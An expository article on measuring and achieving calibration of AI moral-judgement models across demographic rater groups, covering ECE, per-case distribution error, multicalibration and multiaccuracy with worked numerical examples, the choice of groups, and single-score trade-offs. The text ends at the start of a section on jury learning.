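# Calibration of AI moral judges within demographic and value groups

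## What it means for a moral judge to be calibrated

An AI moral judge is a model that reads a description of an act and states a probability that people would condemn it. The judge is calibrated when its probabilities match the verdicts people give. For example, when it gives acts a 70% chance of condemnation, people condemn them about 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated for the population as a whole and still be far off for women, people over sixty, or religious conservatives, if their verdicts differ from everyone else's. Researchers therefore need to check calibration separately for each group, using data on who gave each verdict.

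Models of this kind draw on descriptive ethics, the study of the moral judgements people actually make. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), an early example, collected about 625,000 verdicts on 32,000 anecdotes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where posters describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

### What the probability refers to

In one of the posts that Lourie and colleagues collected, the poster describes turning away an insurance salesman at the door. The poster recognized what he was selling from his uniform and flyers, said "Sorry, not interested" before he could speak, and closed the door. A friend thought this was rude. All seven people who voted judged that the other party was in the wrong, not the poster.

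The people who vote are raters, each vote is a verdict, and the share of raters who give a certain verdict is its verdict rate. Here the verdict rate for condemning the poster is 0 out of 7. Lourie and colleagues treat such a tally, once turned into shares, as an estimate of the probability that a member of the community holds that opinion. A moral judge's output has the same meaning. If it states 0.10 for the door case, a rater drawn at random should condemn the poster with probability 0.10. (Seven verdicts pin the rate down only loosely: a true rate of one in ten would produce seven acquittals in a row almost half the time.)

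The definition is incomplete until we specify the pool from which people are drawn at random. The pool could be Reddit voters or the adults of a country, and people who have worked in sales might judge the door case differently.

A language model can yield a number for the door case in several ways, and the results need not agree. One such number is the model's internal probability of printing the word "wrong". *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues against reading such numbers as probabilities of events, using the example of a biased coin. A model trained to imitate text will reproduce whatever people tend to write about coin tosses. A model trained to answer correctly does best by answering "heads" every time, so its probability for that word goes to 1 even if the coin lands heads only 60% of the time. Of these outputs, only an explicit report of the odds is meant to estimate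 how often the coin lands heads. The same problem arises with moral verdicts. If 70% of raters condemn an act, training for the expected answer pushes nearly all the probability onto "wrong", so it no longer reflects the 70%. A moral judge must therefore state its probability explicitly.

### Calibration, probability bands and ECE

Write *f(x)* for the probability of condemnation that the judge states for case *x*. Draw a case *X* at random, then a rater at random, and let *Y* be 1 if the rater condemns and 0 if not. The judge is calibrated if

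$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A judge seldom states exactly the same figure often enough for anyone to check this directly. Evaluators instead sort its judgements into probability bands, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compare averages within each band. The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the bands together:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,v(B_m) - s(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

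Here *n* is the number of judgements, *B_m* is the set of judgements in band *m*, *s* is the average stated probability in that band and *v* is the verdict rate there. Suppose a judge has read 100 cases. Fifty fall in a band where its average stated probability is 0.10 and raters condemn at a rate of 0.14. Another thirty fall in a band where these figures are 0.50 and 0.40, and the last twenty fall in a band where they are 0.90 and 0.75. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08.

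Machine-learning papers usually define ECE a little differently (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). They compare the probability the model gives its most likely answer with how often that answer is correct. With only two possible verdicts, it is simpler to use the probability of condemnation throughout.

A well-known weakness of ECE is that it depends on where the bands begin and end. In Pavlovic's toy example of nine predictions, going from five bands to ten leaves half of the bands empty and two with a single prediction each. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) avoid bands in *Measuring multi-calibration*. They sort the judgements by stated probability and keep a running total of outcome minus stated probability. Their measure is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total, divided by the number of judgements.

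A worse problem is that a useless judge can score perfectly. Among the individual verdicts in one portion of the *Scruples* data, 29.8% put the author alone in the wrong. A judge that stated 0.298 for every anecdote, without reading any, would have an ECE of zero on those verdicts, even though it would rate the door case the same as a confession of theft.

A judge's calibration score also depends on what its answers are compared with. Many evaluations reduce the raters' votes to a majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can penalize a judge that reports the vote share exactly. Suppose 70% of raters condemn an act and the judge states 0.70. The majority label is "condemn", so the judge counts as right in every such case and looks underconfident by 0.30. On a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each (a language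 task, not a moral one), a hypothetical model that reproduced every vote share perfectly had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had an ECE of 0.14, and since lower is better, it appeared better calibrated than the perfect model.

This example doesn't fully support the advice in that title. The problem comes from using the majority label, and it disappears if each rater's verdict is counted separately. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, still use ECE, but they score the model against labels drawn at random from each item's raters and average over 100 draws. In their small simulation, labels split 70 to 30 on one cluster of items. A standard correction fitted to majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against the randomly drawn labels from 6.26%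 to 9.64%.

### Matching the vote share on each case

Part of the critique survives the change of target. ECE averages over all the cases in a band, and errors on single cases can cancel. Baan and colleagues propose measuring each case on its own, with what they call the human distribution calibration error, or DistCE. It is the total variation distance between the judge's probabilities and the raters' vote shares on case *x*:

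$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\bigl|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

The sum runs over the possible verdicts *c*, and *π_c(x)* is the share of raters who chose *c*. With two verdicts, the formula reduces to the gap between the stated probability of condemnation and the verdict rate.

Suppose 95% of raters condemn a man for reading his partner's private messages, and 45% condemn another man for missing his brother's wedding for a work trip. The judge assigns 0.70 to both cases. The average verdict rate in the band is (0.95 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.70, so the judge is calibrated and its ECE is zero. Yet it is 0.25 too low for the messages and 0.25 too high for the wedding, and it gives the same number to two cases that raters judge very differently. A judge with a DistCE of zero on every case must be calibrated, but a calibrated judge can still be wrong about every case.

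A stated 0.5 is ambiguous in this way, as Lourie and colleagues noticed. It can mean an even chance that everyone condemns the act or that no one does, or it can mean certainty that half of people condemn it. A randomly drawn rater condemns with probability 0.5 under both readings, so a calibration check cannot distinguish them, but DistCE can. Suppose a model always outputs 0.5. If the raters are unanimous on every case, condemning the act in half of the cases and not in the other half, the model is off by 0.5 each time. If they split evenly on every case, it is exactly right. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their models to output a distribution over possible verdict rates instead of a single figure, which separates the model's own uncertainty from disagreement among people.

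The two measures can also give different results in practice. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, which sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor. ECE against the majority label fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Errors are of a similar size for moral verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of people who found the behaviour in 1,618 Reddit dilemmas acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. With two possible verdicts, that gap is DistCE, and it averaged about 0.25 for OpenAI's models of the time. This average doesn't show whether the models were calibrated, because the gaps within a band could run in both directions and cancel, or run mostly in one direction.

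Agreement scores are cruder than either measure. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, sorted the choices of models and people into three classes: for breaking a moral rule (above 0.6), against breaking it (below 0.4) and ambiguous (in between). A model at 0.95 and a human share of 0.65 count as agreeing, even though they differ by 0.30.

DistCE is stricter than calibration, but the main reason to use calibration is that it needs fewer verdicts per case. DistCE needs enough verdicts on each case to estimate its vote share, and the median anecdote in *Scruples* has eight from all raters combined. Calibration pools verdicts across all the cases in a band, so a few per case can be enough. This matters a good deal once the raters are split into groups, since each group has only some of a case's verdicts.

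### Groups of raters and groups of cases

"Group" can refer to the people who give moral verdicts or to the cases they judge. A rater group is a set of raters who share a trait, such as women or people under thirty. A case group is a set of cases that share a feature, such as posts about money or posts written by women.

Reddit data can include both rater groups and case groups. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, assembled 126,716 verdicts with the gender and age of both commenter and poster. Female commenters are a rater group, and posts by women are a case group. The groupings interact. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, and 5.4 points more likely if the other party to the quarrel was also of the opposite gender. A judge could thus be right about women's verdicts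 on average and still be slightly too high or too low on women's verdicts about men.

Studies of bias in language models often vary only the case being judged. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) gave the models four versions of each Reddit post, covering every combination of male and female poster and counterparty, and counted how often the verdict flipped. This tests whether a model treats men and women alike when judging them, but it cannot show whether the model's probabilities match the verdicts that male and female raters give. From here on, "group" means a group of raters unless the word "case" comes before it.

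For a rater group *G*, calibration is the same condition as before with the draw restricted to the group's members:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\ \text{rater} \in G) = p$$

The left side changes from group to group, but the judge's number stays the same because its input is the case, with no information about the rater. Guy and colleagues note that good calibration over a whole population does not guarantee good calibration within any particular part of it. A small example shows how poor calibration within a group can be.

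Suppose the judge assigns a 0.70 probability of condemnation to each case in a set. Four fifths of the raters condemn these acts at a rate of 0.80, and the remaining fifth at a rate of 0.30. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70.

| Raters | Share of all raters | Verdict rate | Judge states | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
| Majority | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 too low |
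| Minority | 20% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 too high |

The judge is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 0.40 for the minority. It also predicts that most of the minority condemn these acts, when most do not. The overall check does not reveal this because the groups' errors, weighted by group size, cancel exactly. DistCE computed from the pooled vote does not reveal it either. If every case has an overall verdict rate of 0.70, the judge's DistCE is zero on each, but the judge is still off by 0.40 for the minority. Baan and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that one collection of votes may contain subpopulations that the pooled share does not represent.

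More generally, if two groups' verdict rates differ by *d* and the judge states the pooled rate, the judge's error for a group that makes up a share *w* of the raters is (1 − *w*) × *d*. The smaller the group, the larger the error. Lopsided pools like the one in the example are easy to find, and women wrote 81% of the verdicts that Hou and colleagues analysed. But the in-group effects in their data are a small fraction of the example's 50-point difference, and errors of 0.40 would occur only between groups that disagree far more sharply than Reddit's men and women seem to.

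No single number can fit both groups in the example. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration in every group of a chosen collection at once, so the same problem arises when the groups are made up of raters.

### Vote shares and correctness

A critic may fairly object that a judge tuned to vote shares is calibrated to the wrong thing, because 70 per cent of people can be mistaken and a vote share is therefore not the probability that a verdict is correct. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, trace the confusion to two ways of reading a model's output. Some researchers take 0.70 as the chance that the model's answer is right, others as the share of people who would choose that answer. Baan and colleagues want both kinds of information and doubt that one number can convey both.

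Where a right answer exists, an answer's vote share differs from the probability that it is correct. Suppose ten raters choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. Each rater is independently right 70% of the time, and they split seven to three. The odds in favour of the majority are (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the majority is right with probability 0.97, although its vote share is 0.70. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found the same pattern in 39 sets of human labels. Vote shares, read as probabilities of correctness, were underconfident, with an average ECE of about 12%. The paper also proves that, under broad conditions, vote shares become calibrated in this sense as the crowd grows only if the crowd's average accuracy approaches 100%.

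All of that presupposes an answer key, which moral cases lack. This problem was central to the dispute over Delphi, a 2021 model built on a large bank of people's moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presented Delphi, distinguished the descriptive claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the prescriptive claim that abandoning babies is bad, and classed Delphi as descriptive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that the model blurred this distinction. It argued that even a diverse and representative bank of judgements would be useful only for describing morality, and that a system whose last step is to judge is normative in aim, even if its makers say otherwise.

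This objection is a reasonable criticism of how people might use a moral judge. Someone who reads 0.70 as "probably wrong" has confused what people judge with whether the act is wrong, which is easy to do. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* itself cites evidence that people are readier to say an act should be avoided if they believe most others avoid it. But the objection doesn't apply to measuring calibration, because the target here is what people judge. "A randomly drawn rater would condemn this with probability 0.70" is a factual claim that one can test by asking raters.

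The choice of target also determines how to treat the minority in the example, whose verdict rate is 0.30. With people's verdicts as the target, the judge should have stated 0.30 for them. If the target were correctness, that rate would be evidence about their reliability, and a method that weights raters by estimated accuracy could discount their votes.

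## The 2018 multicalibration algorithm, applied to a moral judge

Checking calibration separately for women, men, younger raters and older raters can miss large errors. Suppose gender and age divide a pool of raters into four equal cells, and the judge gives every case in some set a 0.60 probability of condemnation. The raters condemn these acts at the following rates.

| Raters | Younger | Older | Both ages |
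|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both genders | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people, but it is off by 0.20 on every intersection of gender and age. It scores too low for younger women and older men, and too high for younger men and older women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the same pattern with race and gender. Its hypothetical classifier approves only black men and white women, so it approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women.

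Errors in real data would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but partial cancellation is enough to mislead. If the errors in the four cells are +0.10, −0.04, −0.04 and +0.10, every check on a single trait shows an error of 0.03. Kearns and colleagues found that standard learning methods produced violations of this kind on real datasets, though they measured false positive rates rather than calibration.

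### Cases paired with raters

Multicalibration allows groups to overlap, so the collection can include intersections of traits as well as single traits. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Multicalibration* (2018) for algorithms that make predictions about individuals, so their groups are sets of individuals. A moral verdict involves both a case and a person judging it, so the natural translation is to treat each input as a pair *z* = (*x*, *r*), where *x* is a case and *r* is a rater with certain recorded traits. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the rater condemns the case.

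A group is then any set of pairs, so the same definition covers rater groups, case groups and combinations such as "women judging posts by men".

Pairing each case with the rater's traits also guarantees that the problem has at least one solution. A judge that sees both can state a different probability for each group, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated the true verdict rate on that case among people with those traits. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023) use this fact in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, where they treat multicalibration as a problem with many objectives, one for each way of over- or underestimating on each group and band. Their predictor may be any function of the input, so it can output the true probabilities, which meet every objective at once. That no longer holds if the judge cannot see the traits that define the groups.

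### The definition

The preprint of the 2018 paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), gives a version of the definition that an algorithm can achieve with finite data. It has a tolerance α and a band width λ. Write *S_v* for the pairs in group *S* whose stated probability falls in band *v*. A judge *f* is (α, λ)-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,f(z) - Y \mid z \in S_v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

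for every group *S* in the collection and every band *v* that holds at least a share αλ of the group's pairs.

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.10 there are ten bands, and in each one a group's verdict rate must lie within 0.05 of the average stated probability. Bands with less than 0.5% of the group's pairs are exempt, because so few verdicts give a poor estimate of the rate. Together, the exempt bands always hold less than 5% of the group's pairs. The algorithm's guarantees also assume that each group makes up at least a minimum share γ of all the pairs.

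In the four-cell example, the judge that always states 0.60 is multicalibrated on the collection {women, men, younger, older}, with zero calibration error. If the collection also includes the four intersections, the judge fails at any tolerance below 0.20. Calling a judge "multicalibrated" is therefore meaningful only when the collection is specified.

### Multiaccuracy

Hebert-Johnson and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, which drops the bands. In every group, the average stated probability must come close to the average verdict rate. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, write it as

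$$\mathbb{E}[\,c(z)\,(f(z) - Y)\,] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in a class } \mathcal{C}$$

where *c* can be the function that equals 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, or its negative, so that the condition limits errors in both directions.

A judge can be multiaccurate and still mislead anyone who reads its individual probabilities. Suppose it predicts a 0.20 chance of condemnation by women in half of the cases and 0.80 in the other half, but women condemn at rates of 0.40 and 0.60 respectively. Both averages are 0.50, so the judge is multiaccurate for women, but it is off by 0.20 in each half because it overstates how much women agree. A judge that stated only 0 or 1 could also be multiaccurate if it stated 1 about as often as each group condemned, but it could be calibrated only if each group's verdict on every case were unanimous. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic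 Implications of Multicalibration*, make the same point about predictors in general and show that multiaccuracy is identical to a condition that complexity theorists had already studied in 2009.

Multiaccuracy requires only one comparison per group, instead of one for each band within each group. That is enough to estimate a total, such as how many of 10,000 moderation decisions older raters would object to, but not to tell what a rating of 0.80 means when the judge gives it to a particular act.

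### The algorithm step by step

The 2018 algorithm corrects a judge by repeated small repairs:

1. Start with any judge, such as a finished language model or a rule that states 0.50 for everything.
2. For each group in the collection and each band that is large enough, use collected verdicts to compute the average of *Y* − *f*(*z*).
3. If that average is larger than the tolerance in either direction, add it to every stated probability in that slice of the group, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
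4. Sort the new probabilities into bands and search again. Stop when no slice fails.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap. A woman of 25 belongs to both "women" and "younger raters", and if each group had its own correction, she would get two different probabilities for the same case. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives this as the reason recalibrating group by group fails. The 2018 algorithm amends a single judge instead. But adjusting the probabilities for women also changes them for younger women, which may undo an earlier round's correction for younger raters, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends.

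The proof that it does end tracks the expected squared error, E[(*Y* − *f*(*z*))²], also known as the Brier score. Take a slice *B* that contains a share *m* of all pairs, and let *d* be the average of *Y* − *f* there. The shift replaces *f* by *f* + *d* on the slice and changes nothing elsewhere. Within the slice, the squared error falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f)^2 - (Y-f-d)^2 \mid B\bigr] = 2d\,\mathbb{E}[Y-f \mid B] - d^2 = 2d^2 - d^2 = d^2.$$

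Over all pairs, the squared error therefore falls by *m* × *d*². Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 never increases the error, because every verdict is 0 or 1. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below zero, and each repair lowers it by at least a fixed amount, so the number of repairs is finite.

Every repair has a *d* of at least α and an *m* of at least αλγ, so the algorithm can make at most 1/(α³λγ) repairs. For α = 0.05, λ = 0.10 and groups that each contain at least 10% of the pairs, the limit is 800,000. In this worst case, every repair is as small as the rules allow. In small examples, the algorithm finishes almost at once.

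The algorithm can only estimate *d* from a sample. If it shifts by an estimate *r*, the squared error falls by *m* × (*d*² − (*d* − *r*)²), which is still positive as long as *r* misses *d* by less than the size of *d*. A greater danger is that if the search uses the same verdicts repeatedly, it will eventually find slices that look wrong by chance. Kim and colleagues assume a fresh sample for each round in their version, and suggest adding noise when verdicts are scarce.

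### Two worked runs

In the earlier 80/20 example, the judge assigns 0.70 to everyone, but the majority, four fifths of the raters, condemn at a rate of 0.80 and the minority at a rate of 0.30. Suppose the algorithm starts with the minority's slice, which has the largest average error.

| | States for majority | States for minority | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
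| Minority shifted by −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.178 |
| Majority shifted by +0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.170 |

The shifts lower the squared error by 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.032 and 0.8 × 0.10² = 0.008, or 0.04 in total. This is the variance between the groups' verdict rates, the part of the original judge's squared error that group membership explains. The remaining 0.17 comes from disagreement within the groups.

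Correcting the predictions for minority raters makes the judge miscalibrated overall. It was perfectly calibrated for raters as a whole at first, but once the minority's predictions move out of the 0.70 band, only majority raters remain in it, and they condemn at a rate of 0.80. The algorithm would therefore make the second shift even if the majority were not listed as a group, provided that the collection of groups included "all raters".

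On the four-cell example with single-trait groups, the algorithm makes no changes because no listed group shows an error. When the intersections are also listed, it makes four shifts of 0.20, each on a quarter of the pairs. Each shift lowers the squared error by 0.01, so the total reduction is again 0.04.

The proof covers the squared error over all pairs, so the error for some raters can still grow. Suppose the judge gives 0.60 for all women, but younger women condemn at a rate of 0.80 and older women at 0.60. A shift for women as a whole moves the judge's figure to 0.70, which reduces the error for younger women from 0.20 to 0.10 but raises it for older women from 0 to 0.10. A later round reverses that increase only if older women are a group in the collection. Kim and colleagues designed their multiaccuracy algorithm to limit such harm. If the original model classifies a group accurately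 and the algorithm's search procedure can identify that group, the group's classification error cannot rise much.

Multicalibration also shares a weakness with ordinary calibration, which is that a judge can satisfy it without distinguishing between cases. A judge that always gave the average verdict rate of the rater's own cell would be multicalibrated on women, men, both age groups and all their intersections. More generally, if the groups are unrelated to the outcome, a predictor that always reports the population average passes, as Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues (2021) note in *Scaffolding Sets*. Two partial remedies are to start from a judge that already distinguishes cases well, since the repairs never raise its overall squared error, and to add case groups to the collection. *Scaffolding Sets* shows that a multicalibrated predictor must be close to the true probabilities if the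 collection includes, for each true probability, the set of all inputs that have it. Nobody knows those sets in advance, so the paper presents a method for trying to learn them from data, but in general nobody can tell whether it has worked.

### When there are too many groups to list

The search in step 2 goes through the collection one group at a time, which is easy for a dozen groups, but the number of groups grows quickly when the collection includes intersections. With *k* yes-or-no traits, a group can require, exclude or ignore each trait, which makes 3^*k* groups, or 59,049 for ten traits and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

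One can avoid this by treating the search as a learning problem. Each collected verdict has a residual, *Y* − *f*(*z*). Where the judge states 0.60, the residual is +0.40 for a rater who condemns and −0.60 for one who doesn't. If the judge errs on a group, membership in that group helps predict the residual, so one can search for such groups by training a model to predict residuals. Theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. Whenever some rule in a given class correlates noticeably with the labels, the learner must find a rule that correlates with them at least a little, without assuming that any rule in the class fits the labels well.

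Hebert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a weak agnostic learner for the class of groups can replace the exhaustive search, and that any method that produces multicalibrated predictors for the class can also solve the learning problem. Kearns and colleagues independently proved a similar equivalence for checking other fairness measures. The result is discouraging in theory, because agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case even for simple intersections of traits. In practice, ordinary methods such as logistic regression and boosting often do well on such problems, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search the groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a crime dataset.

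The learner can still miss patterns in the residuals. In the four-cell example, a linear regression of the residuals on gender and age finds nothing, because neither trait alone predicts them. The regression does find the pattern if it includes the product of the two traits. A decision tree can also find it by splitting on gender and then on age, although the first split brings no improvement. Whoever picks the learner therefore also picks, perhaps without noticing, which groups the judge will be calibrated for.

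Checking whether an existing moral judge is multicalibrated can be harder than building one that is. Okoroafor measures multicalibration error by adding up a group's errors over all the bands, and proves that for some classes of groups no efficient algorithm can approximate this error for a given predictor, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. For the same classes, an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor from scratch. Checking is hard because the predictor can be too high in some bands and too low in others, and Okoroafor's exact method needs a separate search for every combination of highs and lows. Ten bands require 1,024 searches, which a computer can manage, so an auditor could keep the computation feasible by using a few coarse bands. The auditor is then likely to run out of verdicts before computing time, since with a fixed number of bands,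 halving the margin of error on the estimate takes about four times as many verdicts.

### Choosing the groups

No judge can be calibrated on every possible group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Likewise, the raters who condemned a given act form a group with a verdict rate of 1, and those who didn't form a group with a rate of 0. Someone has to decide which groups count, and *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) observes that this choice is independent of the choice of calibration notion.

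Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises it as an objection to calibration as a standard of fairness. In the four-cell example, the same rater belongs to the groups of women (0.60), younger raters (0.60) and younger women (0.80). Adding her religion may change the rate again. All of these rates are correct, and which one the judge should match depends on what people want from it.

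Burhanpurkar and colleagues argue for including a broad collection of groups. A short list tends to contain the groups that have advocates, and some people have been subordinated for so long that they accept their treatment as justified and won't ask to be listed. Including every group that a small computation can recognize protects them without their having to ask. This is a strong argument against a list drawn up by committee, but someone still has to choose which traits to record, because the computation can use only those. If a survey never asked about caste or disability, those groups are covered only to the extent that other answers predict who belongs to them.

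Engineers also have a practical reason to avoid listing groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that practitioners at Meta often struggle to say which groups they want to protect, and that the answer changes with law and policy. Their method needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and uses decision trees to find the regions where a model errs. This is a sensible default for a moral judge. Choosing the features is still a value judgement, but it is a shorter and more public decision than one about thousands of groups.

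Researchers must also choose how to treat small groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 intersections from just six traits, so most intersections will contain few people. Some definitions multiply a group's error by its share of the data. An error of 0.40 on 1% of the pairs then counts as 0.004 and passes a tolerance of 0.01. If researchers collect more verdicts from that minority until it makes up 5% of the data, the same error counts as 0.02 and the judge fails. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this weighting lowers the standard for the groups that fairness is meant to protect and rewards developers for not collecting data about them. The 2018 definition avoids the problem for the groups it covers because it uses the average error within each slice, but it gives no guarantee for a group below the minimum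 share γ.

Haghtalab and colleagues offer a compromise in which a group's tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of its share of the data, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the same scaling for group averages. If the tolerance for the whole population is 0.02, a group with 1% of the data may be off by 0.20 on average. Under weighting by share, the limit would be 2, which has no effect because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The square root matches how sampling error shrinks as data grow, so it is a reasonable description of what an auditor can detect, but a much less convincing one of what a small group is owed.

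Himmelreich and colleagues would keep one standard for all groups and make the uncertainty explicit, which leaves open who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor has 50 independent verdicts from a small group in one band. The judge states a 0.38 probability of condemnation, the group condemns at a rate of 0.30, and the tolerance is 0.05. The observed gap of 0.08 exceeds the tolerance, but the margin of error is about 0.11, so the true gap may not. The auditor has to pass the judge if it is presumed calibrated until the data show otherwise, and fail it if the presumption is the opposite.

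## Jury learning and other answers to groups that judge the same case differently

The 2018 algorithm can give women and men different probabilities because its input includes the rater's traits. Many AI moral judges don't receive those traits. A model that screens comments for a website, or estimates how people would judge a user's quarrel, receives only the case and outputs one number for every group.

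If two groups condemn the same cases at rates of 0.80 and 0.30 and the judge gives both the same probability *p*, its errors are |0.80 − *p*| and |*p* − 0.30|. These add up to 0.50 if *p* is between the two rates and to more if it is outside them, so the judge is off by at least 0.25 for one of the groups. More data or a better model can't lower this minimum, because the case contains no information about the rater.

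### Choosing one number for two groups

A judge can be calibrated for two groups that disagree. Suppose it states 0.60 for two equally common kinds of case. Women condemn the first kind at a rate of 0.80 and the second at 0.40, and men do the reverse. Both groups condemn at an average rate of 0.60, so the judge is calibrated for each, even though it is off by 0.20 for each group on every case. Disagreement prevents calibration for both groups only if their average rates differ across all the cases given the same score. If calibration is also required for each group within each kind of case, the errors no longer cancel, and a single score can't be calibrated for both women and men.

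When the disagreement between groups doesn't cancel out, someone has to choose a single number. Three reasonable rules for choosing it give different answers in the earlier example, where a majority of 80% condemns at a rate of 0.80 and a minority of 20% condemns at a rate of 0.30.

| Rule | Judge states | Error for majority | Error for minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the pooled verdict rate | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
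| Make the two errors equal | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimize the worse-off group's squared error | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The last rule allows a larger calibration error for the majority than for the minority, although it may look like the fairest. A group's expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is its verdict rate. The first term comes from disagreement within the group and the second from miscalibration. At *p* = 0.50 the total is 0.16 + 0.09 for the majority and 0.21 + 0.04 for the minority, or 0.25 each. The majority's calibration error can be larger because its members agree with each other more. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that whenever one predictor serves several populations, even the predictor with the smallest possible worst-case loss can have unequal calibration errors across them. They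 call this disparity fundamental.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, showed that ordinary training often produces group calibration. Under reasonable conditions, a predictor deviates little from group calibration if its expected loss is close to that of the best possible predictor. For a moral judge, the best possible predictor uses the rater's group as an input. Its expected squared error in the 80/20 example is 0.17, while a judge given only the case can't get below 0.21, however long it trains.

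### Agnostic multicalibration

Haghtalab and colleagues study the problem as agnostic multicalibration. Their predictor is given some features (here, the case) but not the protected ones that determine group membership (here, the rater's traits). Each group has its own best predictor, and if these differ, there may be no single predictor calibrated on all the groups. The definition therefore allows each group's error in each band to reach a tolerance plus a baseline *B*, which represents error that no predictor could avoid.

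Haghtalab and colleagues reject the obvious baseline, the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve, for two reasons. Reaching it can take a number of samples that grows with the number of distinct inputs. The predictor that reaches it also behaves strangely where groups disagree, hedging by scattering its predictions over as many bands as possible.

Scattering improves the score because this version of the definition weights errors by the size of the group and band. Suppose two groups of equal size have verdict rates of 0.80 and 0.30. A judge that states 0.55 for every case has an error of 0.25 on each half of the data, which counts as 0.125. If the judge instead states 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 for a fifth of the cases each, with a separate band for each number, the largest error is 0.35. But that error applies to only a tenth of the data, so it counts as 0.035, an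 improvement of almost three quarters. Each group's average error is still 0.25, and cases that people judge identically now get different numbers. Under the 2018 definition, which has no such weighting, the largest error would count as the full 0.35.

The relaxed definition proposed by Haghtalab and colleagues requires the same prediction for any two inputs with the same mix of group memberships, which rules out scattering. It also replaces the baseline with a multiaccuracy baseline, the smallest worst-case error that a predictor can achieve on whole groups, without dividing them into bands. An algorithm can meet this standard with a number of samples that depends on the complexity of the groups, not the number of distinct inputs. If all the groups share the same best predictor, the baseline is zero and the definition reduces to ordinary multicalibration.

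Neither part suits moral judges well. If the same pool of raters judges every case, every case has the same mix of groups, and the first part, taken literally, requires the judge to give every case the same number. It makes more sense where visible features hint at the group, as an address may hint at race. The second part allows larger errors for smaller groups. In the 80/20 example, the baseline is lowest where 0.8 × |0.80 − *p*| equals 0.2 × |*p* − 0.30|, which happens at the pooled rate of 0.70, where both products are 0.08. A judge that answers 0.70 therefore meets the standard exactly, even though it is off by 0.40 for the minority.

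### Jury learning

The alternative to a single number is to predict individual raters' labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement, with separate tasks for predicting each item's label distribution and predicting which label each rater chose.

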